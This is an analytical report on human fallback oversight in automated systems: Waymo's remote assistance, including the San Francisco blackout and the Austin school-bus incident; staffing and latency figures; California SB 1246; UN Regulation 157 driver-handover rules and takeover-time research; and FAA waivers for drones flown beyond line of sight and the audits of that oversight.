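Markey's report takes the spread in delays as a sign that each company has chosen its own safety threshold, which seems right. It is less clear how much the delays matter. The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. A car at 35 mph travels about 13 feet in 250 milliseconds. That delay is a serious problem for someone steering remotely, but a small one for someone who needs several seconds to study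 a picture from a stopped car.

By that reasoning, Tesla's latency figures would have been the most useful, but it disclosed none. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Worst-case latency also matters more than typical latency. May Mobility has one of the fastest connections on average, but its worst case is several times slower.

Markey also objected to where Waymo's assistants work. About half are in the Philippines and hold driver's licenses issued there, and no other company in the inquiry uses overseas staff. The concern is reasonable because the rules of the road differ between countries. Waymo could easily test it by giving assistants in Michigan and the Philippines the same recorded scenes, whose correct answers are known, and comparing their error rates. The results of this seeded test would be better evidence than where the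 assistants are licensed.

The companies replied that the assistants only advise. All seven said their driving systems would ignore dangerous advice. Companies also said that cars are often designed to enter a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over, if they cannot reach an assistant in time. Markey's office objected that this assumes the car can get off the road without the assistant's guidance.

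If the reply is right, remote assistants add little to safety, and a permit condition requiring them mainly protects traffic flow. If they do matter for safety, a regulator would need to know how often the cars depend on them. The companies did not give Markey that number, which would also help show whether the reply is right.

### How many assistants are enough

Waymo disclosed that in February 2026 it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one assistant for every 43 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports the same figures from the company's answers.

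Whether 70 is enough depends on how often cars send requests and how long each one takes. If *N* cars each send *r* requests an hour, and a request occupies an assistant for *t* hours, the average number of busy assistants is

*B* = *N* × *r* × *t*.

The two cases below are illustrative and assume that all 3,000 cars are on the road.

| Requests from each car | Length of each | Requests an hour, whole fleet | Assistants busy on average |
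|---|---|---|---|
| One every two hours | 1 minute | 1,500 | 25 |
| One every ten minutes | 3 minutes | 18,000 | 900 |

The same ratio of assistants to cars is more than enough in the first case and far too low in the second, and a regulator who knows only the ratio cannot tell which case applies.

Waymo's other figures narrow the range. Its cars provide more than 400,000 rides a week and drive more than four million miles. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week. If they were never idle, that would be about 106 seconds per ride, or under 11 seconds per mile. The real figure must be lower, because assistants have slack time and some of the 70 belong to the Event Response Team, which handles collisions and emergency services. So on average, Waymo's fleet cannot be close to the second case. Its cars could still be sending one short question on every trip,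 and the public has no way of knowing whether they are.

An average below 70 does not prevent waits either. If requests arrive at random and keep 65 of the 70 assistants busy on average, roughly four requests in ten will have to wait. In the first case, where the average is 25, the number of cars needing help at any moment would vary by about five either way if they needed it independently, and the chance of more than 70 needing it at once would be less than one in a trillion.

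That calculation fails when one event affects many cars. Suppose a power cut darkens a city's traffic lights while 1,000 cars are out. Each car meets a dark signal after every three minutes of driving and sends a request that takes an assistant a minute to answer. Answering every request without delay would keep 250 assistants busy. Seventy assistants can answer only 70 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer about every 14 minutes and stands still for about 11 of them.

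A fixed ratio of assistants to cars is an expensive remedy. At one assistant for every three cars, Waymo would need 1,000 assistants for its fleet, of whom 25 would be busy in the first case. If every car stopped at once, two-thirds would still have to wait for an assistant to respond.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one of those calls. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

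The 1,593 figure counts stops, and one car can stop many times. Some later accounts overstate the number of stalled cars. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), for example, refers to thousands of stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's entire fleet across all its cities was about 3,000 two months later.

Waymo said soon afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person, and that the outage had caused a spike in these requests and a backlog. One car making this cautious request would have been harmless, but hundreds of cars made requests that evening and blocked streets.

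The telephone line failed separately. Thirty-one calls are not many for a company of Waymo's size, so a 53-minute hold suggests that very few people were answering or that they were overloaded with other work. Waymo counts its Event Response Team, which coordinates with emergency responders, among the 70 assistants, so a single event can increase demand on that group from both cars and dispatchers.

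California's 30-second rule directly addresses the second failure, but the new immobilization reports may miss much of the first. The Assembly's hearing paper gives the blackout as an example of immobilization, though it also says the cars eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot. On a literal reading, a car that waits 20 minutes for an answer and then drives on has not been immobilized, because nobody had to retrieve or drive it.

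Waymo has since updated its software to handle dark signals better, which should prevent a repeat of that surge, but the next one may have a different cause. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, mentions traffic jams on July 4 alongside the outage as a reason for the public scrutiny of self-driving cars. A regulator could prepare for unforeseen causes by requiring a drill in which the company simulates several hundred requests at once and reports how long the last car waited. The drill could be run without any cars on the road.

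### The Austin school bus

Remote assistance came late in San Francisco. In Austin, Texas, a remote assistant replied while the car was still waiting at the scene but gave the wrong answer.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the incident, partly from video. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of an undivided road. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended two stop arms. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No," and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the stop. Nobody was hurt.

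The last of the five steps in a rescue clearly failed. The assistant was on duty, received the question and had the authority to settle it. The car was stopped, so there was no obvious reason to hurry. Nobody outside the investigation knows why the answer was wrong. The images may have been poor, or the assistant may have looked at them too quickly. Another car had driven past the bus between the question and the answer, which might have made it look as if traffic could go.

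In his report, Markey asks whether the assistant held a US license and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither a missing license nor a slow connection seems a likely explanation. The assistant was in Michigan, where Waymo has US staff, and the typical delay for those staff is 150 milliseconds, which is too short for the position of a bus with its stop arms out to change much.

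The incident is stronger evidence on Markey's other point, which concerns the companies' assurance that a car can reject bad advice. A driving system can sensibly reject an instruction to drive into something its sensors have detected. But this car sent a question because its system needed help determining whether the signals were active, so it had little basis for rejecting the assistant's answer.

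An invented example shows how hard it would be for a car to refuse an assistant's answer. Suppose the system estimates a 70% chance that the signals are active, and assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No," that chance falls to about 4.5%. Following the answer is reasonable in that it is probably right, but in about one such case in 22 the car would pass a bus that is loading children. If a second assistant also said no, and the two made errors independently, the chance would fall to about 0.1%. Their errors might not be independent, since both could be looking at the same bad picture. Even so, a second opinion takes only a few seconds while the car is stopped, and it seems a better safeguard here than the car's ability to refuse. Companies could also support their assurance by publishing how often their cars reject an assistant's answer and how often those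 rejections are correct.

Waymo had already tried to fix its cars' behavior around school buses. On December 10, 2025, it filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) with NHTSA, which describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still on or its stop arm was still extended. The company said it had finished updating the software by mid-November, two months before the incident in Austin.

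On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Austin's school district has documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools have documented six.

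The repair depends on the cause. Some cars may have misjudged the bus without any human involvement, which would be a software defect. Others may have followed a wrong answer from a remote assistant, in which case Waymo would need to change the wording of the question, the training of assistants or the way the system treats their replies. NHTSA should be able to tell the two apart from Waymo's records of questions and answers. The NTSB is investigating the January incident together with similar ones in Austin. Its account is preliminary, and it had apparently not announced a probable cause by early December 2026.

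### What newer laws and bills would require

After the blackout, California state senator Dave Cortese proposed much stricter rules in Senate Bill 1246. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee considered in April 2026 would require a robotaxi company to have at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every three cars. These workers would all have to be in the United States and hold a California license. Technicians would have to reach an incident within ten minutes. Companies would also have to report each month how often people needed to take control of a car or did so, and regulators would publish the figures.

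Companies called the ten-minute rule infeasible, pointing out that some California highways have more than 60 miles between exits. Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that the staffing ratio did not account for requests per hour, trip or mile. The staffing calculation supports that objection and also supports disclosing the request rate, since nobody can set a sensible staffing level without it.

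The governor signed a milder version on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect in July 2028. The official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), mentions no staffing ratio. Companies must instead maintain enough communications capacity for the maximum number of concurrent remote sessions. This requirement rightly addresses peak demand rather than the average. But "communications capacity" appears to mean network links, and a company could have 1,000 open channels with only 70 people to answer them. The requirement's effect will depend largely on how the department interprets the phrase.

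Only remote drivers now have to work in the United States, so Waymo can keep its assistants in the Philippines. The digest also omits the monthly figures on human control. Companies will send the department quarterly data on how fast technicians arrive and on responses to crashes, obstructions, immobilizations and fleetwide failures, and the department will publish summaries. During a fleetwide failure that may endanger traffic or impede emergency crews, companies must immediately tell local authorities where their cars are.

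SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that a company can be fined up to $10,000 per vehicle if a car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes after officials have asked for a technician. The Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* describes a car stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City in August 2025, which a highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to reach and move. The threshold is fairly forgiving, since a delay of that length might just escape the top fine.

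Staffing ratios are still being debated. Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, describes a revised bill in Washington, DC, that would let the city's regulator set ratios of remote operators to cars and limit the operators' hours. The bill would also cap each company at 200 vehicles. The cap may limit a simultaneous failure more than a ratio would, because it limits how many cars can stop in the city at once.

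At the federal level, Senator Edward J. Markey asked NHTSA in March 2026 to investigate remote assistance across the industry. His office also announced a forthcoming bill with standards for where assistants work, their qualifications and the latency of their connections, along with "robust reporting requirements." That bill had apparently not been introduced by early December. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced a separate bill on emergencies. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reports that the bill's supporters want national standards to keep driverless cars from impeding emergency operations.

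An earlier proposal, the AV Safety Data Act, might produce more useful data. The bill, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in January, would direct NHTSA to require companies to report miles traveled, injuries and unplanned stoppages. Depending on how NHTSA defined a stoppage, companies might have to report a car that waits 20 minutes for an assistant and then drives away, which California's definition of immobilization excludes.

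## Cars that hand control back to the driver: UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157 sets the conditions for approving cars that drive themselves on motorways and hand control back to the driver when they reach a limit. The driver is the human fallback but, unlike a safety driver, does not have to watch the road while the system is on. Sensors in the cabin check throughout the trip that the driver is able to take over, and the car stops if the driver does not respond to a request to do so.

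The rule covers "automated lane keeping systems", which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without input from the driver. Amendments in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h (about 81 mph). The systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States or China. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a log of changes to vehicle rules, describes four later supplements, none of which appears to alter the driver checks or the handover times.

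According to a regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, driver assistance supports a driver who remains responsible for controlling the car, while only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage from driving. Under Regulation 157, the driver's role is therefore to take back control when the system hands it over, not to catch misjudgments that the system fails to detect.

### How the car judges that a driver is available

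The simplest checks are whether the driver is in the seat and wearing the seat belt. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles, the car must issue a transition demand, a request to take back control.

Wakefulness is harder to check. The system must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs have each shown in the past 30 seconds that the driver is available. The regulation's examples include blinking, eye closure, conscious head or body movements, and use of a driver-only control. Without those signs, the car must warn the driver immediately. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand.

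A driver engrossed in a film on the dashboard screen still blinks and moves, so would probably pass the availability check. This is consistent with letting drivers disengage, but an "available" driver may not know what the surrounding traffic is doing. The manufacturer chooses which signs of availability to use and has to justify them with documented evidence, so two approved cars could apply rather different tests.

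### From the first warning to a stopped car

For a planned event, one known in advance such as the car's motorway exit, the car must issue a transition demand early enough that it can stop before the event if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event.

The car keeps driving during the demand. It switches off any film or game on its own screens, and within four seconds it must escalate the warning and add a vibration or another signal the driver can feel. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk maneuver", but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand started. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s².

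The table applies these limits to a driver who falls asleep at 130 km/h just after giving the last signs of being available.

| Stage | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| The last signs of availability expire | Up to 30 s | 1,080 m |
| The car warns the driver | Up to 15 s | 540 m |
| The car issues a transition demand and waits | At least 10 s | 360 m |
| The car brakes to a stop | About 9 s | 160 m |

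The car could travel more than two kilometers in just over a minute with nobody awake. A camera that detects closed eyes would usually shorten this, but a manufacturer could also lengthen it by waiting more than ten seconds, since the regulation sets a minimum and no maximum. The delay is tolerable as long as the car can handle whatever happens in the meantime.

The car has to handle a sudden obstacle without the driver's help. At 130 km/h, its sensors must have a range of at least 150 meters, a distance the car covers in about four seconds. A driver who uses the full ten seconds to take over will be too late, so the regulation requires the car to stop for a blocked lane by itself. In those cases, the driver mostly takes over afterwards to resume the trip, much as a remote assistant does.

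Drivers matter more when the car is badly damaged. After a severe failure, the system may be unable to meet the regulation's requirements and only has to "aim at" a safe transition of control to the driver. It may begin the stopping maneuver immediately, without the ten-second wait.

Stopping also carries a risk, because a car that cannot change lanes by itself will stop in its lane with traffic coming up behind it. The regulation limits such cars to 60 km/h. A faster car must be able to change lanes during the maneuver, for example to reach the hard shoulder, but it should do so only if that reduces the risk.

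### How the car decides that the driver is back

During a transition demand, a driver can regain control by taking hold of the steering wheel, provided the system confirms that the driver is attentive. The system counts drivers as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, are looking at the mirrors, or have turned their head mainly toward the driving task. This check is stricter than the one for availability.

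A driver can also take over by holding the wheel and braking or accelerating, and the regulation requires no attention check in that case. The exception is reasonable, because a person braking to avoid a crash should not have to wait for a camera to confirm that they are attentive. But it also lets a startled driver take control before understanding why the car issued the demand.

The regulation provides some protection after the handover by requiring other safety systems, such as automatic emergency braking, to stay on when the lane keeping system switches off. Uber's test car in Tempe had no such backup.

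### Touching the wheel and understanding the road

Whether ten seconds is enough depends on what the driver has to do in that time. For years the main evidence was about how quickly people react. The meta-analysis *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. People took over sooner in urgent situations and after practice, and later if they had been holding a device or doing a visual task.

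*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* cites an average reaction time of about 2.72 seconds from earlier research and describes it as the generally accepted minimum for a safe takeover. Many drivers are slower than average, so this is a poor minimum. In the paper's tests of two real cars in situations their systems could not handle, the cars asked the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving the lane. A driver who relied on the request had almost no chance of responding in time. Regulation 157 deals with this problem by requiring the system to keep driving while it waits for the driver to take over.

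Many experiments measure only the time until the driver's first movement, so ten seconds may be less generous than the 2.72-second average suggests. In the simulator study *Highly automated driving*, drivers had eight seconds to regain control, and pressing a pedal, turning the wheel or pushing a button on the wheel counted as doing so. A person can do any of these without having looked at the traffic. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, notes that researchers use terms such as "takeover time" and "reaction time" inconsistently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

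Regaining awareness seems to take longer. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct where the other cars had been and how fast they were moving. Participants stopped getting better at placing the cars after roughly 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their judgments of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. Drivers may not need a complete picture to stay in their lane safely, and watching a clip is different from driving. But someone who grips the wheel after three seconds might need several more to know whether the next lane is free, so ten seconds is about borderline for that purpose.

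Recent experiments measure drivers' awareness separately from their takeover performance. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) tested drivers in a simulator across nine scenarios, combining three levels of traffic with three side tasks. It assessed awareness with questionnaires and eye movements, and performance by reaction time and the quality of the takeover. A regulator could use this approach to check whether drivers who react quickly are also aware of the situation around them.

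*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) used a similar design at Delft University of Technology and asked drivers how much more or less time they would have liked. The request to take back control came seven seconds before the car would have reached a collision ahead. The automation had been driving for less than a minute, so the drivers had little time to become drowsy or lose track of the road, whereas a commuter might have been disengaged for an hour.

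*Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026) addressed that by giving participants 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving first. It calls takeover time "informative but incomplete" because a driver can respond quickly and still coordinate the maneuver poorly. Its participants had no side task, so the results may not apply to drivers who are reading or watching something.

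Cameras might eventually estimate a driver's awareness directly. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) combined pupil size and eye movements from the five seconds before a takeover into one score, and compared machine-learning models that predict how fast the driver will react. They recruited 42 people for 168 simulator trials but could analyze only 108 trials from 27 of them. The sample is small, and predicting reaction time does not establish that the driver has understood the scene.

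### What the approval authority tests

Before a manufacturer can sell the car, a national approval authority audits the manufacturer's documents and has the car tested on a track and on public roads. The audit covers the hazard analysis, the evidence for the driver-monitoring criteria and the plans for managing safety after the sale. The authority verifies these through spot checks and must simulate a fault in at least one component to see how the car reacts.

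The authority also tests the handover. It checks that the system won't start without an available driver, that it demands that the driver take over if they unbuckle, that the warnings escalate, and that the car stops if nobody responds. On public roads, the authority must try overriding the system with the wheel, the accelerator and the brake. The road test includes at least five hours in heavy traffic and, if the system is designed for it, ten hours in free-flowing traffic, although 16 hours in total is enough once the car has encountered every mandatory situation.

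This checks presence and wakefulness much better than California's certificates for safety drivers do, because the authority can watch the mechanism work. But it doesn't measure how well ordinary people take over. The regulation requires no sample of drivers and sets no success rate, and it mentions testing with "real end users" only as one kind of evidence a manufacturer might provide.

The regulation offers detailed models of an attentive human driver for deciding which crashes the car must avoid, and one of them assumes a reaction time of 0.75 seconds. It has no comparable model of a driver who has just looked up from a film to take back control.

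A trial with ordinary drivers would help, but a small one would prove little. If 27 drivers all took over successfully, the authority could conclude with 95% confidence only that more than about 89% of similar drivers would do the same. For a more precise figure, it would need data from cars in use.

### What the recorder stores and who sees it

Every approved car already collects some of those data. It must have a recorder, separate from the ordinary crash recorder, that logs interactions between the system and the driver. The recorder stores each activation, each deactivation and the control that caused it, and each transition demand and its reason, such as a planned event, a system failure or an unavailable driver. It also logs emergency maneuvers, minimum risk maneuvers, severe failures and detected collisions. Each entry has a date and time, and the software version must be identifiable.

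An investigator could learn that the car issued a demand at 14:03:10 and that the driver overrode the steering at 14:03:16. These times would establish who was in control when a crash happened, unless it happened very close to the handover, because each timestamp may be off by a second.

The log contains much less about attention. It does not have to record where the driver was looking or which signs the car used to determine that the driver was available. The 15-second warning is not on the list of events, so the log may not show that a driver repeatedly dozed off and woke each time before a transition demand. The list also has no separate reason for a handover in which the driver took the wheel and the car confirmed attentiveness, so investigators may not be able to tell that the check took place.

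Anyone with the right equipment can read the log through the car's standard diagnostic port, but national and regional law determines who may have the data. New entries eventually overwrite old ones. UN experts have considered requiring space for 2,500 entries, which they say is about six months of use.

The approval authority does not routinely receive these logs. Manufacturers must monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones, such as collisions. The authority normally inspects production every two years. If a driver takes nine seconds to respond and then swerves without hitting anything, the event would probably not appear in any report.

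This is a missed opportunity, because handovers are common. A car under Regulation 157 can demand that the driver take over at every motorway exit. If 10,000 cars each did this once a day, their recorders would log 3.65 million handovers a year. Manufacturers could report, without identifying anyone, how long drivers took to respond and how often the car had to stop because nobody did. Those figures would not show how well the drivers understood the road, but they would be far better evidence of readiness than a few days of approval tests.

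In April 2026, the carmakers' association OICA proposed that the authority that granted an approval should upload manufacturers' incident reports to a shared database within 14 days, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This would help countries that accept approvals granted elsewhere. In September, a UN working party adopted a related change that would require the granting authority to consult the other countries concerned at least 30 days before approving a car, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). The final vote is due in March 2027.

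### German and British rules on the person responsible

Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles assigns the fallback role to a person outside the car, called the "technical supervisor". The supervisor can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve a maneuver that the vehicle proposes when it cannot continue alone. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, and the vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The role resembles a remote assistant's in California, but German rules require technical qualifications. An inspector can easily check these qualifications, but having them is weak evidence that a supervisor will approve the right maneuver.

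The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps a person in the car, called the "user-in-charge", and uses the transition demand to divide liability. Once the Act's main provisions take effect, the user-in-charge will generally be immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The immunity continues for a set period after a transition demand and ends even if the user has not taken over. The car must still be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond.

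This gives users a strong reason to respond, and it makes the recorder's timestamps important in court. But the threat of prosecution can't shorten the time a person needs to understand a busy road. If the period is too short, the law will hold some drivers responsible before they are ready to drive, so regulators should base its length on the time drivers need to regain awareness.

### The new UN regulation on automated driving

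A broader UN rule, draft Regulation No. 185, may soon overlap with Regulation 157. A UN forum on vehicle rules adopted it on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on July 30 that the draft will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties, meaning at least 13 of the 62, object. The June vote was unanimous, and a UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* expects the rule to take effect in January 2027.

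The new regulation covers cars with and without a human fallback. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, a car that relies on a "fallback user" must verify that the person is ready before handing over control, and must bring itself to a safe state if the person doesn't respond.

The method of approval differs more. A meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the rule as relying more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Under Regulation 157, evidence on real handovers stays in the car; in-service monitoring could supply it if authorities ask for it. The approach also depends more on how critically each authority reads a manufacturer's argument.

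The details of the attention check will matter too, because a glance at the instruments is poor evidence that a driver has seen the traffic. An April 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would count the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display as relevant places for the driver to look, and in some situations would accept a look at just one of them.

Manufacturers may be able to choose between the two rules. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a proposal to exempt a lane keeping system from Regulation 157 if an authority has already approved it under the new regulation.

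## Drone waivers that depend on a remote pilot

Unlike Regulation 157, which allows a driver to stop watching the road, the US rules for small commercial drones require someone to be able to see the drone throughout the flight. An operator who wants to fly a drone out of sight needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most of the protections the FAA requires in return depend on a remote pilot who may be looking only at a screen.

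### One pilot, one drone, in sight

The rules are in Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, which dates from 2016 and covers drones under 55 pounds. Each flight must have a remote pilot in command, who must pass a written test but not a flying test. The pilot may be in charge of only one drone at a time, must be able to direct it, and must give way to all other aircraft. The pilot must be able to see the drone with the naked eye, although a colleague called a visual observer can do the watching.

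According to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the operator watches to know where the drone is and where it is going, and to check the sky for other aircraft. A map on a screen serves the first purpose well. Watching is harder to replace for the second, because the drone's position doesn't show whether a helicopter is nearby.

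Keeping a drone in sight over long distances is expensive. *Beyond Line of Sight*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the area needing inspection after a disaster may stretch for dozens of miles. If an observer can follow a small drone for half a mile in each direction, a 30-mile power line takes 30 observers.

The FAA can waive the line-of-sight rule, the limit of one drone per pilot and several other restrictions if it finds that the operator can fly safely under the waiver's terms. It cannot waive the requirement that the pilot be able to direct the drone, so even a waiver for hundreds of drones depends on someone being able to intervene.

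By October 2024, the FAA had issued 190 waivers to 134 operators for flight beyond visual line of sight (McNabb, 2025, *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain*). By December 2025, it had approved more than 1,000, according to GAO. If the two counts are comparable, the number of waivers rose more than fivefold in 14 months.

### What a waiver requires of people

The FAA publishes the waivers it grants. A typical waiver names a responsible person, who must make sure that the pilot and any observers know its terms, keep proof of having done so, and maintain a list of the pilots and drones involved. Most other conditions on people come from the operator's own application, which the waiver makes binding.

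| Usual condition | What the FAA sees before approval | What it can see later |
|---|---|---|
| A certified remote pilot in charge | A description of the crew | The list of pilots, on request |
| Visual observers, where the waiver requires them | A description of their role | Flight reports, where the waiver requires them |
| Training | A description of the training | Training records, on request |
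| A way to detect and avoid other aircraft | An explanation of the equipment and procedure | An accident report, if someone is badly hurt or property is damaged |
| A procedure for a lost link | A written procedure | The same |

A lost link is a break in the radio connection between the pilot and the drone. The drone then follows a routine programmed before takeoff, such as flying home or landing where it is. The pilot can do very little at that point, so the lost-link procedure is an automated fallback for when the human fallback is lost. It is the easiest of these conditions to test, since an inspector can ask the pilot to switch off the controller, then watch what the drone does.

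Avoiding other aircraft depends more on the pilot. Most of the waivers rely on ADS-B, a system in which an aircraft broadcasts its position at least once a second and a receiver on the drone or on the ground picks it up. Some drones can then steer away by themselves. Otherwise, GAO explains, the operator has to avoid the other aircraft manually with the detection technologies available. One company GAO visited has an operations center where people monitor nearby aircraft and can direct the company's drones away from them.

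A remote pilot watching a traffic display can have more time to react than one relying on an observer in the field. Suppose a small plane at 120 mph is heading straight for a drone at 30 mph. If the observer spots the plane a mile away, there are 24 seconds to warn the pilot and bring the drone down. A pilot who sees the plane on a display at five miles has two minutes to bring it down.

But the display shows only aircraft that broadcast their position by ADS-B. Gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters don't have to, and the FAA lets some military and police flights switch their broadcasts off. These include the aircraft most likely to fly as low as drones do, in the lowest few hundred feet. Even an alert, well-trained pilot with a working control will miss a crop duster that isn't on the screen. Private pilots' groups and others in general aviation told GAO that the safest arrangement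 today would combine ADS-B with a camera, microphones or ground radar. Extra equipment on the drone adds weight, which also affects safety.

### How the FAA checks

The application is the main check. An operator explains in writing how it will keep track of the drone, avoid other aircraft, deal with failures and prepare its crew. FAA staff then judge whether the explanation is good enough, normally without anyone watching the crew perform.

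Once the flights begin, the FAA may inspect the operator, ask for its records and test the drone, the pilot and any observer. The operator must report an accident within ten days if it causes a serious injury, knocks someone unconscious or does more than $500 of damage to anything other than the drone. These criteria do not cover near misses, such as a drone passing 50 feet from a helicopter. Waivers also expire, usually within four years, and the FAA can review the operation again when the operator applies for a renewal.

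For more complex flights beyond line of sight, the FAA requires monthly flight reports as a condition of its waivers, exemptions and certifications. The reports are meant to inform policy, but they could also be used to check whether an individual operator is complying with its terms if the data were accurate.

Much of the FAA's visible enforcement follows incidents that other people noticed. In 2025, the agency took action against the certificates of eight remote pilots. The cases it describes include a drone that got tangled with a paraglider, one that flew over people at a football game in Baltimore, and one that entered restricted airspace near Mar-a-Lago. A pilot who stops watching the traffic display on a quiet rural route is unlikely to attract a complaint.

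### What the inspector general found in 2016 and 2018

The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, who audits the FAA, has been concerned about this gap for a decade. Before Part 107, the FAA let companies fly drones commercially by exempting them one at a time from rules written for crewed aircraft. The inspector general's *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* counted more than 5,500 of these exemptions.

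The full text of that audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Oversight of UAS Final Report* (2016), explains why the conditions were hard to enforce. The FAA's field offices were responsible for oversight, but headquarters did not tell them where or when most of the drones would be flying. In one case, an FAA office received reports that an operator was regularly flying at night, in violation of its exemption, but did not pass them on to the field offices.

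DOT Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes* (2018), based on audit work from May 2017 to September 2018, found that the FAA had disapproved 73% of requests for Part 107 operational waivers, such as those to fly over people or beyond line of sight. The auditors also found that the FAA struggled to get enough information from applicants and to explain its refusals, so some of those refused may have been safe operators who wrote poor applications. They warned that delays could lead some operators to fly without approval, in which case no human fallback condition would apply to them.

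Oversight after approval was much weaker. The FAA had inspected few operators for compliance with the regulations and their waivers, and its staff had limited access to detailed data on operators, inspections and risks. The auditors concluded that the FAA had no assurance that operators were complying.

OIG auditors made eight recommendations on the FAA's drone waiver processes. The FAA accepted seven and part of the eighth. It rejected two more years of sample inspections and promised new oversight items by August 2019, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *OIG Audit Results Released on FAA Drone Waiver Processes* (2018).

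That refusal seems like a mistake, because sample inspections would reveal an unusual amount here for the effort involved. An inspector can check whether a pilot is present, trained and watching without waiting for something to go wrong. If the FAA picked 59 waiver holders at random, visited them unannounced and found no violations, it could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of holders were out of compliance. Finding ten violations would show that it had a compliance problem.

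### What changed, and the 2025 audit

In August 2019, the inspector general closed the 2016 recommendations on periodic inspections and a risk-based oversight plan. This means that the auditors accepted the FAA's response, but it does not show how many inspections followed or what inspectors found. In October 2019, GAO reported that inspectors it interviewed at 11 FAA district offices had trouble getting key information for drone investigations.

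A later audit, published on June 30, 2025, covered programs in which the FAA works with selected operators on flights beyond line of sight. The main program, BEYOND, began in 2020. By the time of the audit, the waiver process and the FAA's communication with applicants had "significantly improved", according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. However, the audit found problems in the records of who had been watching the flights.

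FAA data showed that one operator had used a visual observer on its beyond-line-of-sight flights, but the operator told the auditors that it had not. Whether an observer was present is about the simplest fact a regulator could record about a human fallback. The auditors also found discrepancies in another operator's flight count and found that the FAA had listed several operators under the wrong program. Manual data entry made such errors more likely.

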